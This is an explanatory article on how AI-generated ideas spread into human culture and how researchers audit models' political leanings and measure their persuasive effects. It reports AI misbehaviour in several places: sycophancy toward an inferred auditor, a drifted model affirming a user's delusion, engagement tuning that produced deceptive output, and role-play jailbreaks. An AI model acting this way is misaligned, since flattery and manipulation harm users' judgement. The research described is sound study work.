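# How ideas from AI systems spread into human culture and belief, and how to detect and limit it

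## How an idea gets from an AI system into a culture

AI systems influence human culture when people adopt words, ideas or beliefs from the systems' output in what they say, think or do. This process is called AI-to-human transmission. The systems are mostly language models, which are programs that generate text, and most people use them through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person who talks to a chatbot may pick up a new phrase, or a new view of a war or a diet, and pass it on to people who have never used the chatbot.

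Writers on AI safety have long discussed an AI that only answers questions, because they thought it would be safer than one that acts. Such a system is a contained AI, meaning that it affects the world only through what people read or hear from it. Most systems that companies run in 2026 are not contained, because they also act through tools such as web browsers, but they all have readers too. Even an AI with no tools and no connection to other machines or networks could change what a country talks about, because its readers can repeat its ideas to colleagues and children, post them on social media and act on them when they vote.

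### Where a model's preferences come from

A company builds a language model in two stages. It first trains the model on a large body of human writing, repeatedly having it predict the next piece of text and correcting its errors. The company then asks people to compare the model's answers and mark the better one, trains a second program to predict those marks, and adjusts the model until its answers score well with that program. Engineers call this second stage reinforcement learning from human feedback. In many newer systems, other AI models supply some of the ratings.

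A model can come to favour a particular word without anyone deciding that it should. Raters are often in a hurry and may give the benefit of the doubt to an answer that sounds careful, so a word that tends to appear in such answers gets slightly higher ratings. Tuning then turns this slight preference, which the raters would hardly notice in themselves, into a strong habit in the model. In the usual form of the method, an answer's probability after tuning is ideally proportional to its probability before, multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the predicted rating and β sets how far the model may drift from its starting point. Suppose that two answers are equally likely before tuning and differ in one word, that the word adds 0.2 to the predicted rating, and that β is 0.1. After tuning, the answer with the word is e² (about seven) times as likely as the other.

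Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest studying training by human ratings as a kind of cultural selection that acts on AI. The comparison is a good one because breeders who select for one trait usually get others with it, and training by ratings may have the same effect.

### The five steps

A habit of this kind can reach the wider culture in five steps: the model's tendency, exposure, adoption, onward transmission, and return to training data. An invented example shows how they connect. (The real case that researchers have followed most closely is the word "delve".)

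Suppose a model uses the word "meticulous" ten times as often as people did before the model existed. This is the model's tendency, and it exists whether or not anyone reads the output. Exposure happens when a student asks the model to comment on her lab notes and reads that they are meticulous. If she says the word in a seminar two weeks later, with no chatbot open, she has adopted it. Onward transmission happens when a person passes on an idea they took from an AI, as when a friend who has never used the model picks up the word from her. The friend then uses the word in a restaurant review, a company collects the review along with billions of other pages, and the next model trains on text in which "meticulous" is slightly more common than before. This is a feedback loop, because AI output has changed what people write and a later model has learned from that writing.

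Any of the steps can fail, and an observer can easily mistake one for another. If the student had pasted the model's paragraph into her report, the word would appear under her name even though she hadn't adopted it. If her friend also uses the chatbot, he may have picked up the word there rather than from her. An idea can become common without people passing it on, as an advertising jingle can, if enough of them hear it from the source. Whether people pass it on matters because the company can largely stop an idea that spreads only from the model by changing the model, but that change comes too late once people are spreading the idea to one another.

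Ideas from an AI system can also return to training data without any person adopting them. People post unedited chatbot answers online, and a later model can learn from those pages.

### Arbitrary and persuasive ideas

An arbitrary idea is one that a model favours because of an accident of its training, without any argument or evidence for it. Examples include the word "meticulous" and a particular first name that the model often uses in stories. A persuasive idea is one that people adopt because of how the model argues for it, whether or not it is true. For example, someone might ask a chatbot about a vaccine and change her mind after an hour of its answers.

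The distinction matters most to anyone who has to prove that an idea spread from an AI system. When people in unrelated jobs and countries all begin to favour the same arbitrary word soon after a model's release, few explanations other than the model fit. But a sound medical argument might have reached the same people through doctors or newspapers, so an investigator also has to estimate what would have happened without the AI system, which is much harder. Some ideas fit both categories. For example, a model might lean towards one side of a tax debate for no good reason and still argue for that side very well.

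Intent also matters. The student's word spread by accident, but a company that tuned its chatbot to praise the company's own products would be spreading an idea on purpose, as would a government that had a chatbot describe a war in the government's terms. Users can also spread ideas on purpose. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay on the internet forum LessWrong, describes Spiralism, a quasi-religious belief that spread through chatbots, and reports that its followers post long AI-written texts partly so that later models will learn from them. People dispute whether a model can itself intend to spread an idea, but the five steps apply either way.

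Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons, as persuasion does. Whether an influence was intended and whether it came with an argument both help to show if it is manipulation, but neither is enough to decide it. For example, a model can flatter a user into a false belief without anyone having planned it, and a health ministry can deliberately spread a true belief without manipulating anyone.

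### How many people read the output

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. That is about one person in ten worldwide. The figure is a year old, and it leaves out users of other companies' chatbots and people who read AI-written text in emails or on websites without asking for it.

At that scale, even a rare habit reaches many people. If each user had one conversation a week, and a quirk in training made a word appear in one conversation out of a hundred, eight million people would read that word every week. People have verbal quirks too, but theirs differ and largely cancel out across a population. A model's quirk is the same in every conversation, and it can appear everywhere on the day the company releases an update.

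A slight, steady push may be able to move a large group, though exposure on this scale does not by itself show that anyone adopts an idea. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, describe a 2021 study in which large groups of people had to invent shared categories for things they had never seen before. Even weak biases in individual judgement predicted which categories the groups settled on. Han and colleagues report an experiment in which a few bots that behaved partly at random made groups of people noticeably better at coordinating. Neither study is direct evidence about chatbots, since the first concerned human biases and the second very simple programs, but they do count against the assumption that a small influence on each person must have only a small effect on the group.

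### Memes and machine culture

The theory behind the last three steps comes from cultural evolution, a field older than language models that studies how beliefs, habits and techniques become more or less common as people learn them from each other. Its best-known term is "meme", which the biologist Richard Dawkins introduced in 1976 for a unit of culture that spreads by copying from one brain to another, somewhat as a gene spreads through a population. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, points out that exactly what counts as one meme is still an open problem.

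Researchers also disagree about whether ideas spread by copying, and a chatbot would matter for a different reason under each theory. According to memetics, ideas compete and the ones people copy most readily survive, so a model matters as a new and very productive source of copies. According to cultural attraction theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber developed, people rebuild an idea each time they pass it on, and the rebuilt versions drift towards forms that come easily to the human mind. A model that rewords millions of emails and essays would also move ideas towards the forms it produces most easily. According to a third approach, which the field calls its standard model, people are choosy about whom they learn from and tend to follow prestigious people and the majority. A chatbot's influence would then depend largely on whether users treat it as an expert, and on whether AI-written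 text makes a phrase look more popular among people than it is.

Jansson points out that people filter what they hear through what they already believe, so an idea's chances of being adopted depend on how well it fits with the rest of a person's outlook. The same sentence from the same model may therefore take hold in one community and not in another. An account of adoption that leaves out existing beliefs cannot explain why people copy some ideas and not others, so it cannot predict which ideas will spread.

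In 2023 Levin Brinkmann and colleagues applied this work to AI in a paper called *Machine culture*. The term covers culture that machines generate or pass along. Han and colleagues divide the subject into three things a machine can do to culture. It can generate something new, and their example is a move that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played against the champion Lee Sedol, which was quite unlike the way people had played. It can transmit what already exists, as a chatbot does when it explains a subject to a student. And it can select, as social media recommendation systems do when they decide which posts people see. A chatbot does some of all three in a single answer, since it words the answer, passes on what others have written and leaves most of it out.

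Researchers use language models to study the state of a culture through its texts, while companies use the same technology to produce more of that culture. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that as the models become better at describing a culture, they become worse at predicting where it will go, because they now help to change it. They compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics. Even if the analogy is strained, anyone trying to measure the effect faces a practical problem, because text from after the release of a popular chatbot can no longer serve as a record of how people write without one.

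### The approval argument

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI came to the subject differently, through discussions around 2015 of designs for an AI that would do whatever its human overseers approved of. One participant recalled, in a comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, arguing at the time that such a system might lead to a "memetic supervirus", an extraordinarily contagious idea. The commenter had thought the design less dangerous than some others in one respect, because an AI that seeks only approval would have no incentive to take over the world.

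An AI that searches for the answer people will approve of most is looking for what seems best to them, and a wide enough search will find answers that seem better than they are. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, an earlier forum post, makes this argument about choosing between possible futures. Some of them would be "marketing worlds", which appeal to the person choosing for reasons that have little to do with being good to live in. The post concludes that a limited and imperfect search is safer than an unlimited one. The same search applied to ideas might arrive at one that people find almost impossible to resist.

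Some experimental evidence now supports the first half of this argument. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a newsletter article, summarises a study that tuned Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to win the approval of an audience of 20 film characters, all played by another language model, GPT-4o mini. The tuning made Qwen3-8B's output more deceptive or inflammatory, although nobody had asked for that. However, the audience was simulated, and the study did not test the second half of the argument. Training of this kind rewards an answer when a rater approves of it, whether or not the rater later repeats it to anyone. It therefore favours persuasive ideas, but not particularly ideas that people pass on.

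The return of model output to training data could supply the missing reason. John David Pressman made this point in an image he published on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to his later comment under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. Arguments about the safety of language models often assumed that a model has no control over the text it learns from. Pressman observed that this assumption fails once companies train successive models, because output that people post online can end up in the next model's training text. Only text that people feel moved to post gains a place in later models this way, and no model has to plan for this to happen.

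It is unclear how much selection of this kind has taken place. One commenter on the same essay objected that the supposed virus had not yet gone through a single cycle of reproduction, so nothing could have shaped it to spread. This is a serious objection, because evolution needs many generations and companies train new models from scratch at most a few times a year. The objection is weaker if the cycle can also run through people who copy prompts from one chatbot to another, since copying a prompt takes only minutes.

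*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, the text of a talk, takes the concern furthest, claiming that cultural evolution running on AI is a risk to humanity's existence. The title refers to a prophecy that led many Xhosa people in southern Africa to kill their own cattle in 1856 and 1857, after which tens of thousands of them starved. Beliefs like that one tend to run out of believers, which gives human culture a crude safeguard against them. A belief that also survives in training data, and that models keep repeating to new readers, would depend less on the fate of the people who hold it. That is a reason to take the claim seriously, but it falls well short of showing that humanity's existence is at risk. A fashion for the word "meticulous" needs only a popular chatbot, whereas this claim requires ideas to spread onward and return to training data, strongly and repeatedly.

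## Finding out which ideas a model tends to promote

An investigator who suspects that an AI system is changing what people say or believe has to start by studying the system. If she doesn't know which ideas the model tends to promote, she can't recognise them in people or separate them from ideas that were already spreading. This is also the easiest part of the investigation, because she can question a model thousands of times without involving any users. She can find the words it uses unusually often by counting them. Identifying its opinions, recurring themes and changes in persona (the character it presents in a conversation) takes more work.

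### Survey questions

The standard way to find a model's moral and political leanings is to ask it questions that a survey has already put to people. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) did this with ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They took 47 questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They asked each model every question 20 times and used its most frequent answer. Repetition matters because a model's answers can vary by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%.

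To compare a model with a person, the researchers divided the distance between their answers by the number of possible answers and subtracted the result from 1. On a question with ten possible answers, a person who chose 3 and a model that chose 7 would score 0.6. The ten models' average scores, across all respondents and all the questions that every model answered, were between 0.58 and 0.75.

The models' answers were closer to those of richer, better educated and less religious people. Among religious groups, Protestants were closest to the models and Muslims furthest away, with a gap of about 0.05. Countries differed more, with a gap of 0.09 between Sweden, which was closer to the models, and Bulgaria. These differences are modest on a scale from 0 to 1, but they suggest where to look for influence. If chatbots shift users' opinions towards their own answers, opinions in Bulgaria have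 further to move than those in Sweden.

The overall scores warrant more caution. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. It also refused to answer about a fifth of the time. The comparison excluded eight questions because at least one model never answered them, and most of those were about controversial topics or specific institutions. It is therefore weakest on some of the subjects where a model's influence would matter most.

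Wightman and colleagues used only English and one wording per question, but language can change the result a good deal. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked leading models to vote in 48 real Swiss referendums, giving them the government's official information in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 voted consistently across the four languages 98% of the time, but Mistral's model did so only 50% of the time. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder effect from a political test in three languages. Each model's exact position moved with the language, but fourteen of the fifteen results fell on the libertarian side of the test's social scale. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) offers a useful design for an audit meant to cover users around the world.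 It uses 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages and compares the models with people in 13 countries.

Some preferences have no matching survey question. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, covers models' preferences among prominent people, companies and countries in its *AI Values Dashboard*. It makes a model choose between two names at a time, for example by asking which person the model trusts more to do the right thing. It presents each pair in both orders because some models favour whichever name comes first, then ranks the names with a points system like the one used in chess. A gap of 400 points means the model would pick the higher-ranked name about ten times as often as the lower one.

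### Whether the answers predict what users read

A chatbot's survey answers may be a poor guide to what it writes when people use it for ordinary tasks, such as drafting a speech or explaining a news story. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' answers to four standard questionnaires on values and personality with how likely the models were to generate text expressing each value or trait. The two methods agreed poorly on which values and traits ranked highest.

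Even switching from general proposals to real decisions can change the result. Barmettler also gave his models a questionnaire that Swiss politicians fill in before elections. Their answers were closest to those of left-wing parties, but when they voted on the referendums, most were closest to centrist parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, although with only eight models he could have missed a moderate link. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, voted no 45 times out of 48, on both progressive and conservative proposals, a resistance to change that its questionnaire answers did not show.

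A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put questions from American opinion polls to six models. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time. When the researchers added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. A similar claim to be a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%.

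Törnberg and Schimmel think the models had already inferred that a left-leaning academic was asking. When the researchers gave no identity and asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, and the models still lean left without any cue. But the experiment changes what an investigator should expect to find in the population. A model that leans towards each user's declared politics would strengthen opinions people already hold, and the national average might hardly move. The leftward default would mostly reach people who give no sign of their politics.

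Researchers can test a model on the tasks people actually give it. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 3,916 templates for writing requests with 212 political issues, all drawn from real conversations with chatbots, and frames each issue in three ways to produce 2.49 million prompts. Researchers can then check whether a model's essays and letters keep taking the same side. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tests advice in a similar way, turning 3,000 Reddit posts from people seeking advice into 15,000 multiple-choice decisions. This lets researchers compare the values a model states with the actions it recommends.

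Some slant can be seen only by comparing two answers, since a reader might find nothing wrong with either one alone. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models with identical requests about matched subjects from the left and right of American politics, such as socialism and capitalism. In one example, GPT-5.5 answered a request to criticise Christianity with a list of ten charges. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms of particular laws and movements. GPT-5.5 was also used to score such pairs for even-handed tone and framing. Seven leading models scored between 25% and 47%, where 100% would mean no detectable difference.

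GPT-5.5 was both a judge and one of the seven models being judged, although the researchers report that other judges ranked the models in the same order. A harder problem is that matched subjects may really differ. If one policy has better evidence than its counterpart, a model that treats the two identically misleads people about the evidence.

Of these methods, only surveys place a model and a population on the same scale, so they are a good way to list suspected tendencies. Before looking for a tendency in people, an investigator should check that it also appears in the text that users read.

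### Long conversations

Questionnaires can find only the tendencies that someone thought to ask about. To find others, testers connect two copies of a model, give them an open-ended first message and let them talk for dozens of turns. They repeat this many times and record the subject and mood at the end of each conversation. When many different conversations end in the same way, researchers call that ending an attractor state.

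Anthropic published the best-known example in May 2025, in its safety report on Claude Opus 4. When two copies of the model talked freely, they nearly always turned to consciousness and their own existence, and many of the conversations moved on to gratitude and spiritual language. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

Independent tests have found more ordinary endings. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a debate about school uniforms in which two small models, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini, stopped arguing and began thanking and praising each other. In another test, GPT-4.1 nano discussed mobile phones in schools with itself and ended up producing nearly identical paragraphs about responsible citizenship. Both endings show what these models do when nobody challenges them,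 though neither amounts to an opinion about uniforms or phones.

Conversations between two models probably exaggerate a model's tendencies, because a human user would get bored and change the subject, but they can also miss a tendency entirely. In an informal test, one person ran about 30 such conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and most ended in repetitive lists about technology. None produced the mystical persona behind Spiralism, which some users had met in long chats with the same model. Another tester reported that the persona was hard to bring about, but that once it appeared, the conversation reliably turned mystical. Investigators should therefore also start some runs from transcripts that users have posted, because a neutral opening may never lead to the themes those users encountered.

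### Persona drift

A persona that appears only late in a conversation is easy to miss when reading transcripts. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure the change inside the model. Working under two research training programmes, one run by Anthropic, the researchers studied three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which anyone with the model's files can read. The researchers told each model to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a prophet, and asked every character the same 240 questions under five instructions. For each character, they discarded the answers that didn't fit the part and averaged the activations for the rest. They did the same for the models' ordinary behaviour, the helpful persona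 that developers call the Assistant.

The researchers looked for the main way in which the characters differed and found much the same result in all three models. Characters such as evaluators and consultants sat at one end, close to the Assistant, and ghosts and bards sat at the other. The researchers then subtracted the average activations for the role-played characters from the average for the Assistant, and named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how closely its behavior matches its usual Assistant character. When the researchers shifted the models' activations away from the Assistant end, the models more readily claimed other identities, and large shifts often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

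The researchers next ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing. They moved well away from it when the user talked through emotional troubles, as in therapy, or discussed the nature and self-awareness of AI. Requests to write in a particular literary voice also moved the models away from the Assistant, while practical questions kept them close to it.

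The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The researchers conclude that the position depends mainly on what the user has just written. A long conversation may therefore drift mostly because the user keeps sending messages that cause drift, and a few practical questions can reverse it. In one test, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to its usual range.

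A model that has drifted far from its usual persona, the Assistant, may support beliefs that it would otherwise question. In another conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." More generally, the further a model had moved from the Assistant in its first answer, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the next question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character it played also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

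To limit the movement, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it, a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the minimum, the rule is:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position along the axis. If the minimum is 5, the rule adds 2 along the axis when the position is 3 and changes nothing when it is 8. The researchers applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

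Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a role to get around the models' safety training. It did not lower the models' overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation about consciousness with capping, Qwen's replies were more measured and no longer encouraged the delusion.

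The method may reduce performance more than these tests suggest. The researchers tried many settings, some of which reduced performance, and the headline result is for the best combination they found. None of the tests measured creative writing or role-play, where users want the model to leave its usual persona. None of the three models was among the most capable, and the users were simulated. Using the method requires access to a model's activations. An outside investigator can get a rougher measure by asking the same survey questions at the start of a conversation and again after ten turns on an emotional subject.

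### Planting an idea on purpose

Most of the tendencies described so far are unintended, but a chatbot's owner can also tell it to promote an idea. Most companies put hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, and they can change them without retraining the model.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that white South Africans are the victims of a campaign of extermination. Many of these users had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. The article quotes a statement from xAI, which said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. According to xAI, the change "directed Grok to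 provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's policies.

xAI added that the person responsible had got around its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It reversed the change and promised further checks. The company did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. It had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an earlier incident in February, which The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) links to the one in May.

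According to the company, the owner did not order the change. The incident still shows how easy it is to plant an idea, since an owner has full authority to edit the same instructions. People noticed this change within hours because Grok raised the subject in answers about baseball. An instruction to favour one side only when users asked about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub, where, as IT-Online reports, the company invited the public to review every change. This helps outsiders, provided that the published text is the one in use. It cannot reveal preferences that come from training. In a demonstration by the non-profit CivAI, almost all of 20 models named Mahatma Gandhi as their favourite person, while the latest Grok models always chose Musk, according to The Decoder. The answers alone do not show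 whether that preference came from an instruction, from deliberate tuning or from the text the models learned from.

### What an audit record should contain

A single audit cannot show that a company has changed its model. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that most chatbots' political answers had not changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted, with Grok as the exception. Comparisons like that depend on someone having kept the earlier answers. TrackingAI, a public website, keeps a running log of models' answers to political questions, with dates and prompts. The Center for AI Safety publishes its exact prompts, settings and results for download. An investigator who wants to detect a later change should keep at least the following:

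| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, date, and whether the test used the public app or the developers' interface | A company can change a model without changing its name, and the app may add a hidden system prompt |
| Any system prompt the tester used, and all settings | Either can change the answers |
| Full wording, language and order of the options | Some models favour the first option or answer differently in another language |
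| Anything the prompt reveals about the person asking | Models adapt their answers to the user |
| The whole conversation before each question | The persona may have drifted |
| Every answer, including refusals | Averages hide refusals and inconsistent answers |
| The scoring method, including the version of any AI judge | A new judge can look like a change in the model |

Running a question more times makes it possible to detect smaller changes in a model's answers. Suppose that a model takes one side of a question in 12 runs out of 20 in May and in 16 out of 20 in June. If the true rate was 70% in both months, a gap at least that wide would still appear by chance about one time in five. With 200 runs in each month and the same percentages, it would appear less than once in ten thousand. The Center for AI Safety runs each pair of names only once in each order, so a change in a single pair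 on its dashboard is weak evidence that the model has changed, though a shift across many pairs could be strong evidence.

An investigator should also keep some questions private. A company that knows the questions can tune its model to do well on them. Even without such tuning, a model may learn published questions and results from its training text. Wightman and colleagues avoided the World Values Survey partly because models have probably already been trained on its questions and results.

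## Measuring whether talking to a model changes what people believe

An audit can show that a model leans towards one side of a question, but not that its answers move readers towards that side. Comparing users with non-users doesn't show this either. If people who talk to a chatbot every day have unusual views on immigration, they may have held those views before they started using it. An investigator needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what the same people would have believed without the conversation. The most reliable way to get one is to randomly assign who talks to the model about the subject.

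### How the experiment works

Researchers first ask volunteers how far they agree with a statement, such as "Britain should build more prisons", on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each volunteer to a group at random. People in the treatment group discuss the statement with a model whose instructions are to argue for it. People in the control group talk to a model about something unrelated, and afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The effect of the conversation is the change in the treatment group minus the change in the control group:

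effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Here T₁ and T₂ are the treatment group's average ratings before and after, and C₁ and C₂ are the control group's. If the treatment group rises from 50 to 61 and the control group from 50 to 52, the effect is 9 points. People would probably have moved about 2 points anyway, perhaps because answering the question once made them think about it. The effect is a difference in average ratings, not the percentage of people who changed sides, since many may have moved without crossing the middle of the scale. Weeks or months later, the researchers ask the question again to see how much of the change has lasted.

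The meaning of the result depends on the experiment's design. A control group that chats about gardening shows what the conversation did compared with no argument at all, but not whether the model did more than a newspaper article people might otherwise have read. People probably change their minds more easily on a question they have hardly considered, so the choice of topic affects the result. If the experiment compares a model with human persuaders, the humans' pay and preparation matter, because outperforming an unmotivated amateur is weak evidence of persuasive skill. A long conversation gives the model more room to argue, but fewer people would sit through it at home. People may also react differently if they know they are talking to an AI.

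### Political arguments

Two large sets of experiments come from overlapping teams at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The average effect on participants' views was 9.4 points. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

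How a company tunes a model seems to affect its persuasiveness more than the model's size does. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in training would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their tuning were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a program to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. They then had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with little computing power could build very persuasive systems, but the program that picked the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, so this system also depended on a large model.

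The second set of experiments asked whether models can beat people who are good at persuading and have money at stake. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. In three of the four experiments, the subjects were ten British policy questions, and a conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. The best performer in each group of skilled persuaders won £1,000. The effects, compared with a chat about something non-political, were:

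| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research, and a say in choosing the issues | 8.3 |
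| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research and 7 of practice | 9.7 |
| Leading AI models | An instruction to argue with information | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations, but it brought no statistically clear improvement. The most persuasive individual, one of the coached debaters, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, still below the models' average. However, everyone was typing to a stranger, and canvassers who are used to meeting people may lose much of their skill in a chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the models may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

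The fourth experiment used real money, because participants give up nothing when they move a slider on a questionnaire. Behaviour also needs its own test because earlier work by some of the same researchers found that a model's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

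### Conspiracy theories

In an earlier and better-known experiment from 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had a model argue against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and had not risen again two months later. The result surprised many people because psychologists had often argued that such beliefs meet emotional needs and so are hard to change with facts.

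Later experiments have supported the main finding. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought the AI was a human, so the effect doesn't depend on people trusting a machine to be neutral. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes a test of the same design with a control group, in which some participants thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person. Belief fell here too, despite the AI label.

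Conversations with models do not necessarily favour the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which Costello and others report that models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. The 2024 result showed that a model can change a strongly held belief, and the model's instructions determined the direction of the change.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People also encounter a model's opinions when they aren't discussing anything with it, for example when an email program offers to finish their sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to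 half of this group that social media is good for society, and to the other half that it is bad.

People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. They may simply have accepted convenient sentences, so the researchers also surveyed their opinions afterwards. In the control group, 35% said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had favoured it. The effect size, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of answers, was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Even among people whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

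The researchers did not measure opinions beforehand, because they feared that people who had stated a view would feel bound to defend it. Random assignment to groups of about 500 makes the groups comparable on average, but without an earlier measurement the study can't show which people changed their views or by how much. The assistant was also far more one-sided than an ordinary one, with 86% of its complete sentences supporting the side it was instructed to favour.

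*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026 by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues, describes two later experiments with 2,582 people in which attitudes again moved towards the assistant's, this time on other topics. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, which also appeared in people who had accepted none of the suggestions. Interactive suggestions moved people more than the same material shown as fixed text, so the arguments alone cannot explain the whole shift.

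*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a likely explanation. The writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant chose which ideas they considered, and its selection leaned one way. The researchers compare this to how newspapers influence which issues the public considers important. They say their work does not strictly establish cause and effect.

### A temporary shift in values

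All these models were told to take a side, but Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested models that were told not to. They asked 200 American adults to advise three strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. After advising each stranger, participants rated how much they resembled 19 short descriptions of a person. From these ratings, the researchers calculated how far each participant favoured personal values, such as success and independence, over social ones, such as tradition and care for others.

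All 200 participants handled the first and third dilemmas alone. For the second, 150 of them spent up to ten minutes discussing the case with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The models were instructed not to recommend anything, and their instructions mentioned no values. All three groups that talked to a model still shifted towards personal values more than the summary group did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (effect sizes of 0.37 to 0.51). The difference had disappeared by the end of the next task, minutes later.

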